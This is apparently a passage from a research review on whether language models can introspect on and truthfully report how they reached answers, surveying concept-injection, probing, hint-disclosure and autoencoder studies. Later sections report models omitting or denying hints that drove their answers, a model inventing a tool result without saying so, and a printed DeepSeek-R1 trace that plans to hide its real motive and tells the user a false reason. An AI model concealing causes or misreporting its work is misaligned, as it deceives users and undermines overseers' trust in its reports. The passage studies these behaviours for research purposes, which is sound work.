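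The most relevant result for self-reports comes from an experiment in which the team gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its answer about the language therefore did not come from whatever guided its writing, which the replacement had left unchanged.

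Similarly, models can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters they have used, yet no numbers appear in the lens as they do this. When someone asks for the count, numbers appear and the answer depends on them. So a model can sometimes bring information into the J-space on request, but the process it is reporting on may not have used that copy. If single-digit lookups in addition are equally automatic, a model might do them correctly without having any information about them available to report.

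Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, discussed the findings with the Anthropic team while the work was in progress and then wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They distinguish two abilities that they think a conscious machine would need. The first is global availability, which means the system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes, and the second is self-monitoring, which means it can gather information about itself and reason with it. They think the J-space meets the first condition but see only preliminary signs of the second.

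One of those signs comes from an experiment in which models had to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They nearly always failed, in that the bridge still showed up in the lens. In the finished version of Claude, words beginning with "fail" also showed up on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the version before post-training, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the bridge. The model seems to be noticing its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that the words might be a reaction to the instruction instead.

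Dehaene and Naccache would like to see tests of whether the J-space represents confidence, errors, and what the model does and doesn't know. They say that genuine introspection in people is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limitation, because in the addition study Claude's description of how it added was very different from how it actually added. They acknowledge that there is still little evidence for this.

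### Concepts and procedures

In the workspace study, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the lens to follow the calculation through the network. On a scale where the last layer is 100, 21 topped the lens's list at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only at the very end. Interventions confirmed that the model used these values at those depths. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven".

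But the main experiments don't include asking a model how it did the calculation. They also don't cover a standalone addition like 36+59, where the lens might miss the most important steps. The lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name, and "a sum near 92" doesn't have one. Swapping number words also worked much less well than swapping countries. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form the lens doesn't capture.

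If someone asked Opus 4.5 about its calculation, it might be able to report that 21 had come up, which would be a report of an active concept. "I added 4 and 17 first and then doubled the result" is a report of a procedure. In this case the procedure is easy to infer from the concept, since multiplying out the brackets would give 8 and 34, with no need for 21. A model that could read 21, 42 and 49 from its own activations, in order, would have good evidence about its method.

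The inference is usually less safe, because the same concept can be active for different reasons. "Spider" might be active because the model worked out which animal spins webs, because the user mentioned a spider earlier, or because a researcher planted it. The model could truthfully say "A spider came to mind" in all three cases, but "I worked out that it was a spider" only in the first. To know how the concept became active, the model would need some state that differs between these cases, and the lens can't show whether it has one. As Gurnee and colleagues admit, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how the model has combined them.

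The same problem would affect any attempt to detect a model thinking about its own addition. If "carry" appeared in the lens while Claude explained how it got 95, that might only mean Claude was about to write the word.

A few results come closer to procedures. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, then had it choose between A and B. Before it answered, the lens showed "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second, and swapping the two reversed the choice. "Switch" both described the model's next action and caused it. If the model later explained that it had decided to switch, and this explanation depended on the earlier state, the model would know a procedure, though a very simple one. Gurnee and colleagues altered "switch" only before the choice. Researchers could test whether the explanation depends on it by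 altering it after the choice and checking whether the explanation changes while the choice stays the same.

The experiment with the unwanted word falls between the two kinds of report. It shows that some models are sensitive to whether a concept was active before the word appeared, which concerns the order of events and not only what is active now. Reporting a procedure with several steps would require much more sensitivity to order.

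### Is noticing enough?

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that privileged access is not enough for introspection. They accept that a model that detects an injected concept has privileged access by definition, because nobody could detect the concept by reading the conversation.

Their argument uses the same measure of information as Harding's criteria. Let t be the text, h(t) the activations it produces, and y the fact the model must report. A task tests for privileged access when I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high, meaning the activations reveal the answer and the text doesn't. But every task a language model performs uses its activations. When a model judges that a film review is positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting. On this argument, detecting an injection seems special only because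 observers can't see the activations.

Introspection in a strong sense, they say, requires a second-order process, one that is about another of the system's own computations. In people, psychologists can distinguish this kind of process from the one that performs the task. Two people can be equally good at a task while one is much better at noticing their own mistakes, and interfering with certain brain regions can disrupt people's confidence without making them worse at the task.

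The three researchers also tested whether models treat their internal states differently from their input. In some trials they injected a concept, as Lindsey had done. In others, which they called the gaslight condition, they left the activations alone and added text that pushed the same concept, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with apples and that everything it wanted to say related to them. In one version of the task, the model could answer only that there had been an injection or that there had been nothing. In the other, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. They could not use Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

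| Model | Injection or nothing | Injection, manipulated prompt or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but it also reported injections when only the prompt had changed | Near chance, with too many answers of "injection" |
| Gemma-3-27B | The same pattern | Mostly answered "nothing", and did not tell injections from manipulated prompts |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reported an injection | Reported an intervention of either kind in at most 7.7% of cases, and did not tell them apart |

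Llama and Gemma reproduced Lindsey's result but then failed to tell a changed activation from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general ability to notice something unusual could explain the original result. They add that even a model that passed the three-way test might not be introspecting, because behaviour alone can't show which kind of process produced it.

They found the evidence weaker still in a study in which models had to predict how strongly their activations favoured a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt that it was Rome. Llama 3-70B got 46% right for the known fact. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", without any of the model's later processing, got 50%, so it isn't clear that the task required even privileged access.

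### The best reply

The three-way test is about where an oddity came from, whereas Lindsey originally asked whether there was one. A person can know that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning. Singh and colleagues themselves note that some prompts would very likely produce much the same activations as an injection, in which case it may not be possible in general to tell the two apart.

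A bad score on this test is weak evidence about what a model can tell about its own states. In the gaslight condition, the prompt contained the text about being obsessed with apples, so a model could have answered correctly just by reading it. Llama and Gemma still failed, which suggests that they had trouble with the task itself. Their answers also varied with the wording of the instructions.

The injections also worked best at different depths. For Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate results came from injections at layer 2 out of 80, where the activations still contain little more than the input, so it is not surprising that a model would confuse such an injection with a change to the prompt. In Claude Opus 4.1, detection peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers. Singh and colleagues also tried later layers and found nothing better, so their choice of layer was fair, but they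 may have been studying a different ability from the one tested in Claude Opus 4.1.

The experiment with the unwanted word gives the strongest reply. Their re-examination didn't cover it, and a general sense that something is unusual doesn't explain it well. Injecting "bread" into a sentence about a painting made the model less likely to report that something had gone wrong. This happened only when the injected concept matched the word. A general sense of unusualness should have had the opposite effect, because the injection makes the model's activations more unusual. At the least, the model was comparing its output with something it had computed earlier.

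Some evidence from inside models partly meets the demand for evidence of a second-order process. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads that best carry J-space contents from one token to another. Sonnet 4.5 then named an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its prediction of the next word in ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions. Switching off random heads did not reduce the naming of injected concepts. Singh and colleagues ask for this kind of selective damage, but these heads carry concepts of every sort, so the damage may only have stopped the concept from reaching the part of the model that writes the answer.

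The circuits that recognize familiar names satisfy a different part of the requirement. They appear to be separate from the circuits that retrieve facts, and they can fail in their own way, by making the model confident when it has nothing to retrieve. Psychologists would treat both features as signs of a second-order process in people. But these circuits respond to a name rather than to an attempt at recall, so the model may never monitor the recall itself.

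The objection is therefore strongest against the detection experiments, where the model may only be detecting that something is odd. It is weaker against the result with the unwanted word, because the model's answer there depended on how its output compared with its own earlier state. But that result concerns only whether the model had been about to produce a single word. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the method a model used, for example by changing a stored trace of how it reached 95 and asking it again how it got there.

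## Whether information about a computation amounts to a belief about it

All three views can accept that a model's activations contain a great deal of information about how it produced an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its activations included "near 92" and "ends in 5", and the computation at later tokens could probably use them. The views first differ on what such information amounts to. A sceptic considers it only a trace of the calculation, while someone who credits models with partial self-knowledge will say that a model can sometimes consult it.

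Information in a model would have to concern the computation, and not just the numbers, to be a belief about the computation. The model would also have to use the information as a believer would, for instance when explaining its answer. Probes can recover a lot of information from activations, but that doesn't settle whether the model has such a belief.

### Carries that probes can read

In November 2026, Dalton published the results of his search for carries in Olmo-3-7B. Addition suits this search because researchers know the correct carry in every column. He used sums of two, four and six digits and trained probes on a checkpoint from early in post-training and on the finished model.

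At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probes correctly predicted whether a column would receive a carry about 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the finished one. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 57%, so the activations contained some information about carries. Two thirds of the way through the model's written working, accuracy had fallen to 57% and 61%, little or no better than guessing. Probes for the digits of the answer did slightly worse than always guessing the most common digit, even though the model usually went on to write the right ones, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

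Dalton then tested whether the model used the carries. He needed pairs of sums in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit, such as 23 + 14 = 37 and 28 + 19 = 47. The ones column gives a 7 in both, but only the second sum carries a 1 to the tens. If a model adds by carrying, giving it the second sum's carry while it works on the first should make it write 47. Dalton's pairs had four digits but followed the same logic, and he counted only the exact predicted answer as a success.

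He first pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found, which had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Next he used a method that learns from 1,024 training pairs which part of an activation to swap. It selected about half of the activation, yet on 64 new pairs the swap produced the predicted answer for only one pair in the early version and eight in the finished one. Finally, he copied over the full activations for the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column. On a separate set of 64 pairs, this never produced the predicted answer.

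Dalton does not conclude that the model ignores carries. It may spread them over many tokens or layers, or encode them in a way that these methods can't isolate. It may also not add by anything like the school method. Another of his experiments suggests that the model may be able to recover a carry from several places, so an edit in one place can fail because the same information survives in another. When he stopped the finished model from reading the statement in its working that applied a carry, the digit in that column changed about as often as when he hid a random statement. When he also hid the statement before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, the digit changed significantly more often than when he hid a random pair, although other digits changed too.

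Suppose, though, that every swap had worked. Dalton would have shown that Olmo adds by carrying, which is a fact about its mechanism. He would not have shown that Olmo believes it. The carry into the tens column of 36 + 59 is a fact about the numbers, so a probe could find it even in a model that never carries. With Z for the carry and M for the method, and H for uncertainty as in Harding's formula,

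H(Z | digits) = 0, but H(M | digits) > 0

for any model that might add the same two numbers in more than one way. The digits settle the carry and leave the method open, so an activation that reveals the carry may reveal nothing about the method.

A decodable carry is therefore at most an intermediate result. It could still matter to a belief about the method, since a model that could tell it had used a carry would have good grounds for saying so. But the carry would have to affect the model's explanation as well as the sum.

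### An expert who goes unmentioned

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh tested whether explanations reuse what drove an answer, with a cause that is much easier to control than a carry. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (C). The expert was always wrong. Each model answered every question with and without this cue, and the effect of the cue was

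effect = P(model answers C | cue) − P(model answers C | no cue)

The subtraction is necessary because models picked the named option about 22% of the time even without the cue. In the three main models, the cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points, so it was a major cause of their answers.

The model then had to complete a reply to "Why did you choose (C)?" that began with "Because". In three of the four models tested, fewer than 2% of the explanations cited the expert. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, 6.4% did, but mostly on questions where the model had resisted the cue. It mentioned the expert in 16.7% of its explanations on those questions, compared with 3.1% where it had followed the cue.

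Eftekharizadeh checked these figures by hand and with a much wider search for any reference to the expert. Across 8,464 explanations, the search found eight mentions that the original count had missed. Seven were in explanations that the 48-token limit had cut off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might therefore cite the cue slightly more often, but counting errors do not explain why the explanations generally omit it.

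This could happen in two ways. The model may construct its explanation from the question and the answer alone, or the cue may shape the explanation even though the model never names it. The text would look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

### From "present" to "causally used"

Researchers have several ways to show that a piece of information matters inside a model, and Eftekharizadeh argues that people read too much into most of them. The paper sums this up in a chain:

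present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

The cue is present in the explanation's activations if a probe can recover which option the expert named. It is attributed if a few components of the network seem to account for most of its effect on the explanation. It is perturbable if changing the activations somewhere in the network changes the explanation. It is causally used only if that change depends on which option the expert named, since altering activations that don't carry this information can also change the explanation.

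To separate use from mere disturbance, every intervention needs a matched "null", an intervention made in the same way but without any information about which option the cue named. What counts is the difference between them:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here I_C is the intervention on the cue, I_0 is the null, and Δ measures how far each moves the model's prediction of the first word of its explanation. A Δ of 1 is the shift produced by rewriting the prompt so that the expert names a different wrong option. The answer under discussion stays at (C) in every condition, so an intervention can change the explanation but not the answer.

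Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of evidence, first searching for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. In earlier work with a different cue, the same method had identified 24 of 476 components that accounted for 91% of the effect on the answer, so it could detect a large effect. For the explanation, the best components did only 1.85 times as well as random ones, below the twofold threshold set in advance, and the signal was too weak relative to the background variation.

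The second experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the prediction by 0.194, but copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so the shift is weak evidence that the explanation uses what drove the answer. Most of the effect came from activations being copied to the wrong positions in the text. After Eftekharizadeh fixed this, the difference between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero.

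The third test was the most precise. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations for each pair of options the expert might name. These directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation that the cue produced on new questions, so the activations clearly contained the cue. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction at the token where the model was about to answer, or replaced its value with the value from a run with a different cue, to see whether the explanation changed.

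Erasing the direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28% of the effect of a real change of cue. This effect was statistically clear and larger than that of a random direction with the same general statistical shape in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh also repeated the whole fitting procedure after scrambling the labels recording which option the expert had named. The resulting direction should have contained no information about the cue, yet erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were about equally large, so size doesn't explain the similarity. Most of the apparent effect seems to have come from the fitting procedure.

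The scrambled control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. It can show that a result is untrustworthy without showing exactly what caused it.

| Model | Effect of the cue on answers | Explanations that cite it | Effect of editing the cue direction, as a share of a real change of cue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | None detectable | Nothing for a control to explain |
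| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.28% | Scrambled labels reproduced most of it |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.01% | Failed the controls |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | 0.05% | Passed when the direction was replaced, but with larger edits than the controls |

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three, is the exception. Replacing its cue direction had a clearly larger effect than either control in all three repetitions, which counted as a pass under the rules fixed beforehand. But the edits to the cue direction were about three times as large as those to the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those to the random one, which could account for the difference. Erasing the direction in the same model, where the edits were of similar size, had no detectable effect.

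The pass has another possible explanation, which applies to the whole study. The answer stays at (C), so changing the expert's choice from (C) to (D) also makes the expert disagree with the answer. A model might react to the disagreement and not to the particular option.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal use of the cue is "not established" in the three main models, which leaves open whether they use it. The edits changed one direction at one token in an early layer, while the expert's sentence remained in the prompt. If the model used that sentence directly when it wrote its explanation, it would have bypassed the edit. The edits would also have missed information stored elsewhere or in a form that a single direction can't capture. The study also used four fairly small models and one artificial kind of cue.

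Even a clean pass would not have shown that the model had a belief about its own computation. "The expert said (C)" is information about the prompt, which the model might use to sound more confident about (C) in its explanation. "The expert's opinion influenced my answer" is a claim about the model, and it means that the answer would have been different, or less likely, without the cue. A model that ignored the expert would have read the same sentence in the prompt, so a state that represents the second claim would have to do more than record what the expert said.

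### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only look for something that researchers have already thought of, such as a carry or a cue. A newer tool might find a model's beliefs about its own processing without anyone specifying them first. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of language models trained together. One, the verbaliser, reads an activation and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise

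‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. A good description is one from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by the philosophers of AI Šekrst and Geld (2026), argues that training does not require a description such as "the model is planning to end the line with rabbit" to report what the model is thinking. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, not an account of what it does in the model. For the addition, a description might read "a sum near 92 that ends in 5, which the model is getting by carrying". The first part might be all that the reconstructor needs. If so, the words about carrying could be false or missing, and the description would score just as well.

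The argument, published in October 2026, isn't based on a new experiment, and it is consistent with words about a mechanism sometimes affecting the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two activations, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The description had picked out something that affected what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. A description that located the same activation but misdescribed its role could have scored equally well.

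The same month, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related prediction on one publicly released autoencoder. Training never makes the tool choose between a true and a false description of the same activation, so its descriptions might be good at telling activations apart and bad at separating truth from falsehood. Denamganaï used the reconstructor itself as the judge. For an activation h and a description c, it gave the score

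score(c) = cos( R(c), h )

where R(c) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from c, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

The tool's own description of an activation gave a better reconstruction than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote the descriptions to make one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave a better reconstruction than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, averaged over 35 conversations. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning barely affected the reconstruction, so the two halves of the tool did not simply rely on a code hidden in the exact wording.

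Two problems limit what the 60.2% shows. The false versions shared at least 96% of their wording with the originals, so the reconstructed activations were bound to be similar. Denamganaï also had to assume that the tool's own descriptions were true, but such descriptions often contain made-up details. Where the original claim was already false, there was no reason to expect it to do better than the false version.

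Every false claim in the test was about the conversation, such as which legal topic the user had raised, so anyone could check it by reading the transcript. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing and describes the results as covering the easiest case. Read together, the two October papers can therefore seem to show more than they do. Denamganaï measured how well descriptions identify contents and found that they miss fine distinctions even in that task. The claim that descriptions don't explain mechanisms is still inferred from how the tool is trained.

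### Can activations tell what made the difference?

Other researchers have come closer to mechanisms by asking about causes. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd things that models did in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out why. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The names of the function's inputs caused the mistake. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

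Another AI model then had to predict whether such edits would change the first model's behaviour. It saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also use a tool that reads activations. None of the three tools tested, including natural language autoencoders, improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But when the first did cause the second, the descriptions stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

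The difference between contents and mechanisms can be measured here. A description can include "parameter names" and "range of values" without including "the names led the model to get the range wrong". The tool may have failed to capture that connection, or the activations may not represent it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities with a test much like Eftekharizadeh's. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. The square had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and tested whether a judge could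 use the autoencoder's descriptions to tell the two kinds apart.

This is a better test for a belief like "the hint changed my answer" than asking what the hint was. The model saw a misleading square and answered wrongly in every case, but the square caused the error in only some of them. An earlier test with the same squares asked whether they marked correct answers, which anyone could work out from the text.

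Scores on the new test rose early in the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing also trained the autoencoder to make fewer false claims and supplied it with activations from more layers and from earlier tokens. These changes improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. One explanation they offer is that activations carry little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances, and that the descriptions already include what information there is.

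If that is right, it is evidence against the model having a hidden belief about the hint's influence. But the autoencoder read the activations at the last black square, before the model had answered, when it could hardly have had a belief about what made it answer as it did. To look for such a belief, researchers would have to read activations during or after the answer, ideally when they ask the model for an explanation.

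Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests gives more support to the view that models register something about their own conduct. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations at the invented result sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". The same procedure gave a false alarm only about 1% of the time on transcripts without an invented result.

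A state that marks a result as made up is closer to information about the model than a carry is, because the model made up the result. But the state might only represent that the record looks fake because the tool failed, which another model could also notice by reading the transcript. To show that the state is about the model's own act, researchers would need to compare it with the same model's activations when it reads an identical record that someone else invented.

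The tools may also supply the information themselves. *Activation oracles*, a related kind of model, answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many of their apparent successes come from paraphrasing text near the activation or from what the oracle learned in training. When asked to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the sum was. If such a tool produces a sentence about carrying, the sentence might likewise come from what the tool learned about school arithmetic in training.

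### An experiment on the method itself

To find a belief about a computation, researchers need two runs with the same text but different mechanisms. They would first find or train a model that can add both by carrying digits and by estimating. In one run they would disable its circuit for estimating, so that it carried, and in the other its circuit for carrying, so that it estimated. They would keep only the sums it got right both ways. Both transcripts would then give 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, for example, without showing which method the model had used.

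The researchers would then lift the restriction and ask the model how it had reached 95. If its explanations matched the method it had used much more often than chance, it would have privileged access to something about the sum. That might only be the disturbance from disabling a circuit, or a leftover intermediate result such as "near 92", which a model that carried wouldn't need. The researchers would have to look for a state that distinguished the two methods across many sums, including sums and ways of switching method that they hadn't used to find it.

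The decisive step would come after the model had written "95". The researchers would replace this state with the one from the other run, everywhere that later tokens could read it, and leave the text and the intermediate results alone. If the explanation used the state, a model that had carried should now say that it had estimated. Eftekharizadeh's formula would give the size of the effect, with M for the method:

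specificity = Δ(I_M) − Δ(I_0)

The controls would include edits of the same size along a direction fitted to scrambled method labels. Another useful control would swap in the state from a different sum done by the same method. The explanation should stay the same if the state represents the method, but include the wrong numbers if the state represents the numbers.

Natural language autoencoders could help find candidates. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the part of a description that says what an activation does, turning both versions back into activations, and steering the model with the difference. Here researchers could change "by carrying" to "by estimating". If the reconstructed activation hardly changed, the reconstruction would not support the original wording. If it did change, they could steer the model with the difference, although this might simply make the model more likely to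 write the word "estimating".

To show a belief, the same swap would therefore have to change both the model's explanation and decisions that don't require it to describe its method. A model that believed it had estimated should become more inclined to recheck sums without a carry, such as 31 + 58. It should also apply new rules correctly, for example by flagging its total if told to flag every total it had reached by estimating. Its answer to the original sum should stay at 95.

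If all this worked, the researchers could take a model that had estimated a sum and give it the internal state that normally follows carrying. If the model then said it had carried, and chose which sums to recheck accordingly, it would be honestly mistaken. If a model with its original state intact said it had carried, but that state represented an estimate and the model rechecked sums as an estimator should, it would be misreporting a contrary belief.

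## Whether models that deny an influence know of it

Finding out how a model added two numbers requires studying its activations. Other causes of an answer are easier for the model itself to learn about because they are sentences it can read, either in its prompt or in its reasoning trace, the long draft that reasoning models write before they answer. A model could know that its answer came from such a sentence in much the way people know what is in their own notes. If models ever hold beliefs that contradict their explanations, these cases are a likely place to find them.

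### Noticing a hint and being moved by it

Most of the evidence comes from studies that give a model a hint, like the expert's opinion in Eftekharizadeh's study, and check whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

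A model that doesn't mention a hint has not denied that the hint was there or that it changed the answer. Only the second denial would be a claim about the model's computation, since the first is about the prompt. The same distinction applies to the expert, and nobody asked Eftekharizadeh's models whether the expert had influenced their answers.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave eleven models questions that contained misleading hints. In ordinary conditions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, in 99.4% of trials they said they had noticed one. Mehta concludes that the models see hints and choose not to report them.

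The 99.4% figure is only for noticing the hint. The hint was still in the conversation when the models answered the second question, so they could have first noticed it then. Mehta also acknowledges that asking about hints may prompt models to say yes. In a related test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. Models also followed the hint in only about 22% of the main trials, so in most of them there was little influence to report.

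In 382 trials, a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta reports that the model denied it afterwards in 317 of these. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4%, because models failed to confirm a hint only about 33 times in the two conditions these trials came from. The figures would fit if models often admitted seeing the hint but denied its influence, but Mehta doesn't report this.

In one task in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers added a cue in favour of one group, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save it. Afterwards they asked two separate questions: whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the choice and, if so, whether it had affected the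 choice.

Some cues backfired, making the model choose the other group more often. In 78% of trials with a significant backfire, the model named the cue and denied that it had any effect. GPT-5.2 did this often. Cues rarely backfired with DeepSeek V3.2, and it admitted the effect in 92% of its cases on this task.

Many of the denials may have been true. Suppose a remark in favour of the young makes a model choose the old 65% of the time instead of 50%, a shift of about the average size on this task. About 50 of every 65 choices of the old would probably have been made without the remark, so a model that denied any effect in all 65 cases would be right in about 50 of them. Some models may also have taken the question to be whether the cue had persuaded them, in which case they could truthfully deny the influence of a cue that backfired. To identify a false denial, researchers need a cue strong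 enough to cause nearly all the answers it is supposed to explain.

### A planted thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found such a cause by writing part of the model's reasoning themselves. They asked for lists that almost always include a particular member, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave that member out, and let the model continue as though it had written the thought.

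Each thought came in two versions. In the extreme version, the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. In the plausible version, it should avoid him because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. For each of 50 questions, the team drew 100 lists from each of three models in each condition. They then asked "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" or its equivalent.

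A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

| Model | Lists with the expected item: no planted thought | Extreme thought | Plausible thought | Replies disclosing the extreme reason | Replies disclosing the plausible reason |
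|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The expected item was missing from fewer than 1% of ordinary lists, so the planted thought caused almost every omission. A model that gave some other reason for leaving out Einstein was therefore almost certainly wrong about that list. The study by Blandfort and colleagues does not allow the same conclusion about individual choices.

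The disclosure rates may be too low, because the paper is inconsistent about when the researchers asked the follow-up. One passage says they asked it only when the item was missing, and another says they asked it after all 30,000 lists with a planted thought. In the second case, some models had to explain why they had omitted an item they had included. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1, which often included the item despite the planted thought. If none of its replies about those lists counted as disclosure, its true rates would be about 7% for extreme reasons and 63% for plausible ones, an even wider gap.

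### Could the models still read the thought?

A model can't report reasoning that is no longer in its context. Christian and Mazor note in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) that some providers delete reasoning traces from a conversation to save space. A model that had lost its trace would have only a list without Einstein and a question about why he was missing. Like Clara, it would have to make up a reason. Hao and colleagues don't say whether the trace stayed in the conversation during their main runs.

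Their results suggest that it usually did. Nothing in a list of physicists suggests that its writer hates humans, so a model that gave this reason had almost certainly read the planted thought. Qwen3-235B gave this reason or an equivalent one in 17.9% of replies. Qwen3-8B did so in only 1.0% of replies overall, but in 24% on one question.

Plausible reasons are weaker evidence, because a model could guess some of them. One planted thought, for example, was to avoid Coca-Cola because of unhealthy sugar consumption, which is an obvious reason. A model without its trace would therefore disclose almost no extreme reasons and a modest share of plausible ones. Qwen3-8B's averages look much like this, so lost context could still explain some of its results. Running the follow-up with and without the trace would show whether it does.

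Hao and colleagues also print two conversations with DeepSeek-R1 in which the model's later reasoning is visible. In the first, the user asks about Einstein, and the model recalls in its reasoning that it omitted him out of resentment towards humanity. It writes "I can't reveal that irrational bias", works out a respectable explanation, and adds that "the user must never know". It then tells the user that the list favoured scientists whose main work came later in the century.

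This is the best candidate in these studies for a lie about the cause of an answer. The model gives the cause in its trace, contradicts it in its reply, and plans to mislead the user. Like the party-planning agent in Smallville, the model has a written statement that guides what it does next, and many theories would count this as a belief. The statement is also about the model itself, since it concerns why the model wrote its list.

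However, the researchers' setup encouraged concealment. They told the model that the user could not see its reasoning, and the thought they planted described the omission as "my own decision". The model may have been playing the role this text suggested, that of a resentful machine. The example is also a single conversation, printed as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models reason like this.

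The second conversation began with the same instructions and the same planted thought. When the user asked about Einstein, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that the list had been "intentionally provocative" and that it should explain the value of a different perspective. It never mentioned resentment. Because even the private reasoning contains the wrong motive, the false reply looks more like a confabulation that the model may have believed. The model may therefore have lied about the same cause in one conversation and been mistaken about it in the other, although its two replies to the user were much alike.

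### Why would a model hide only some causes?

All three models disclosed plausible reasons far more often than extreme ones. This looks like evidence that they withheld knowledge, because a model with no information about the cause of its answer could not disclose it more or less often depending on how embarrassing it was.

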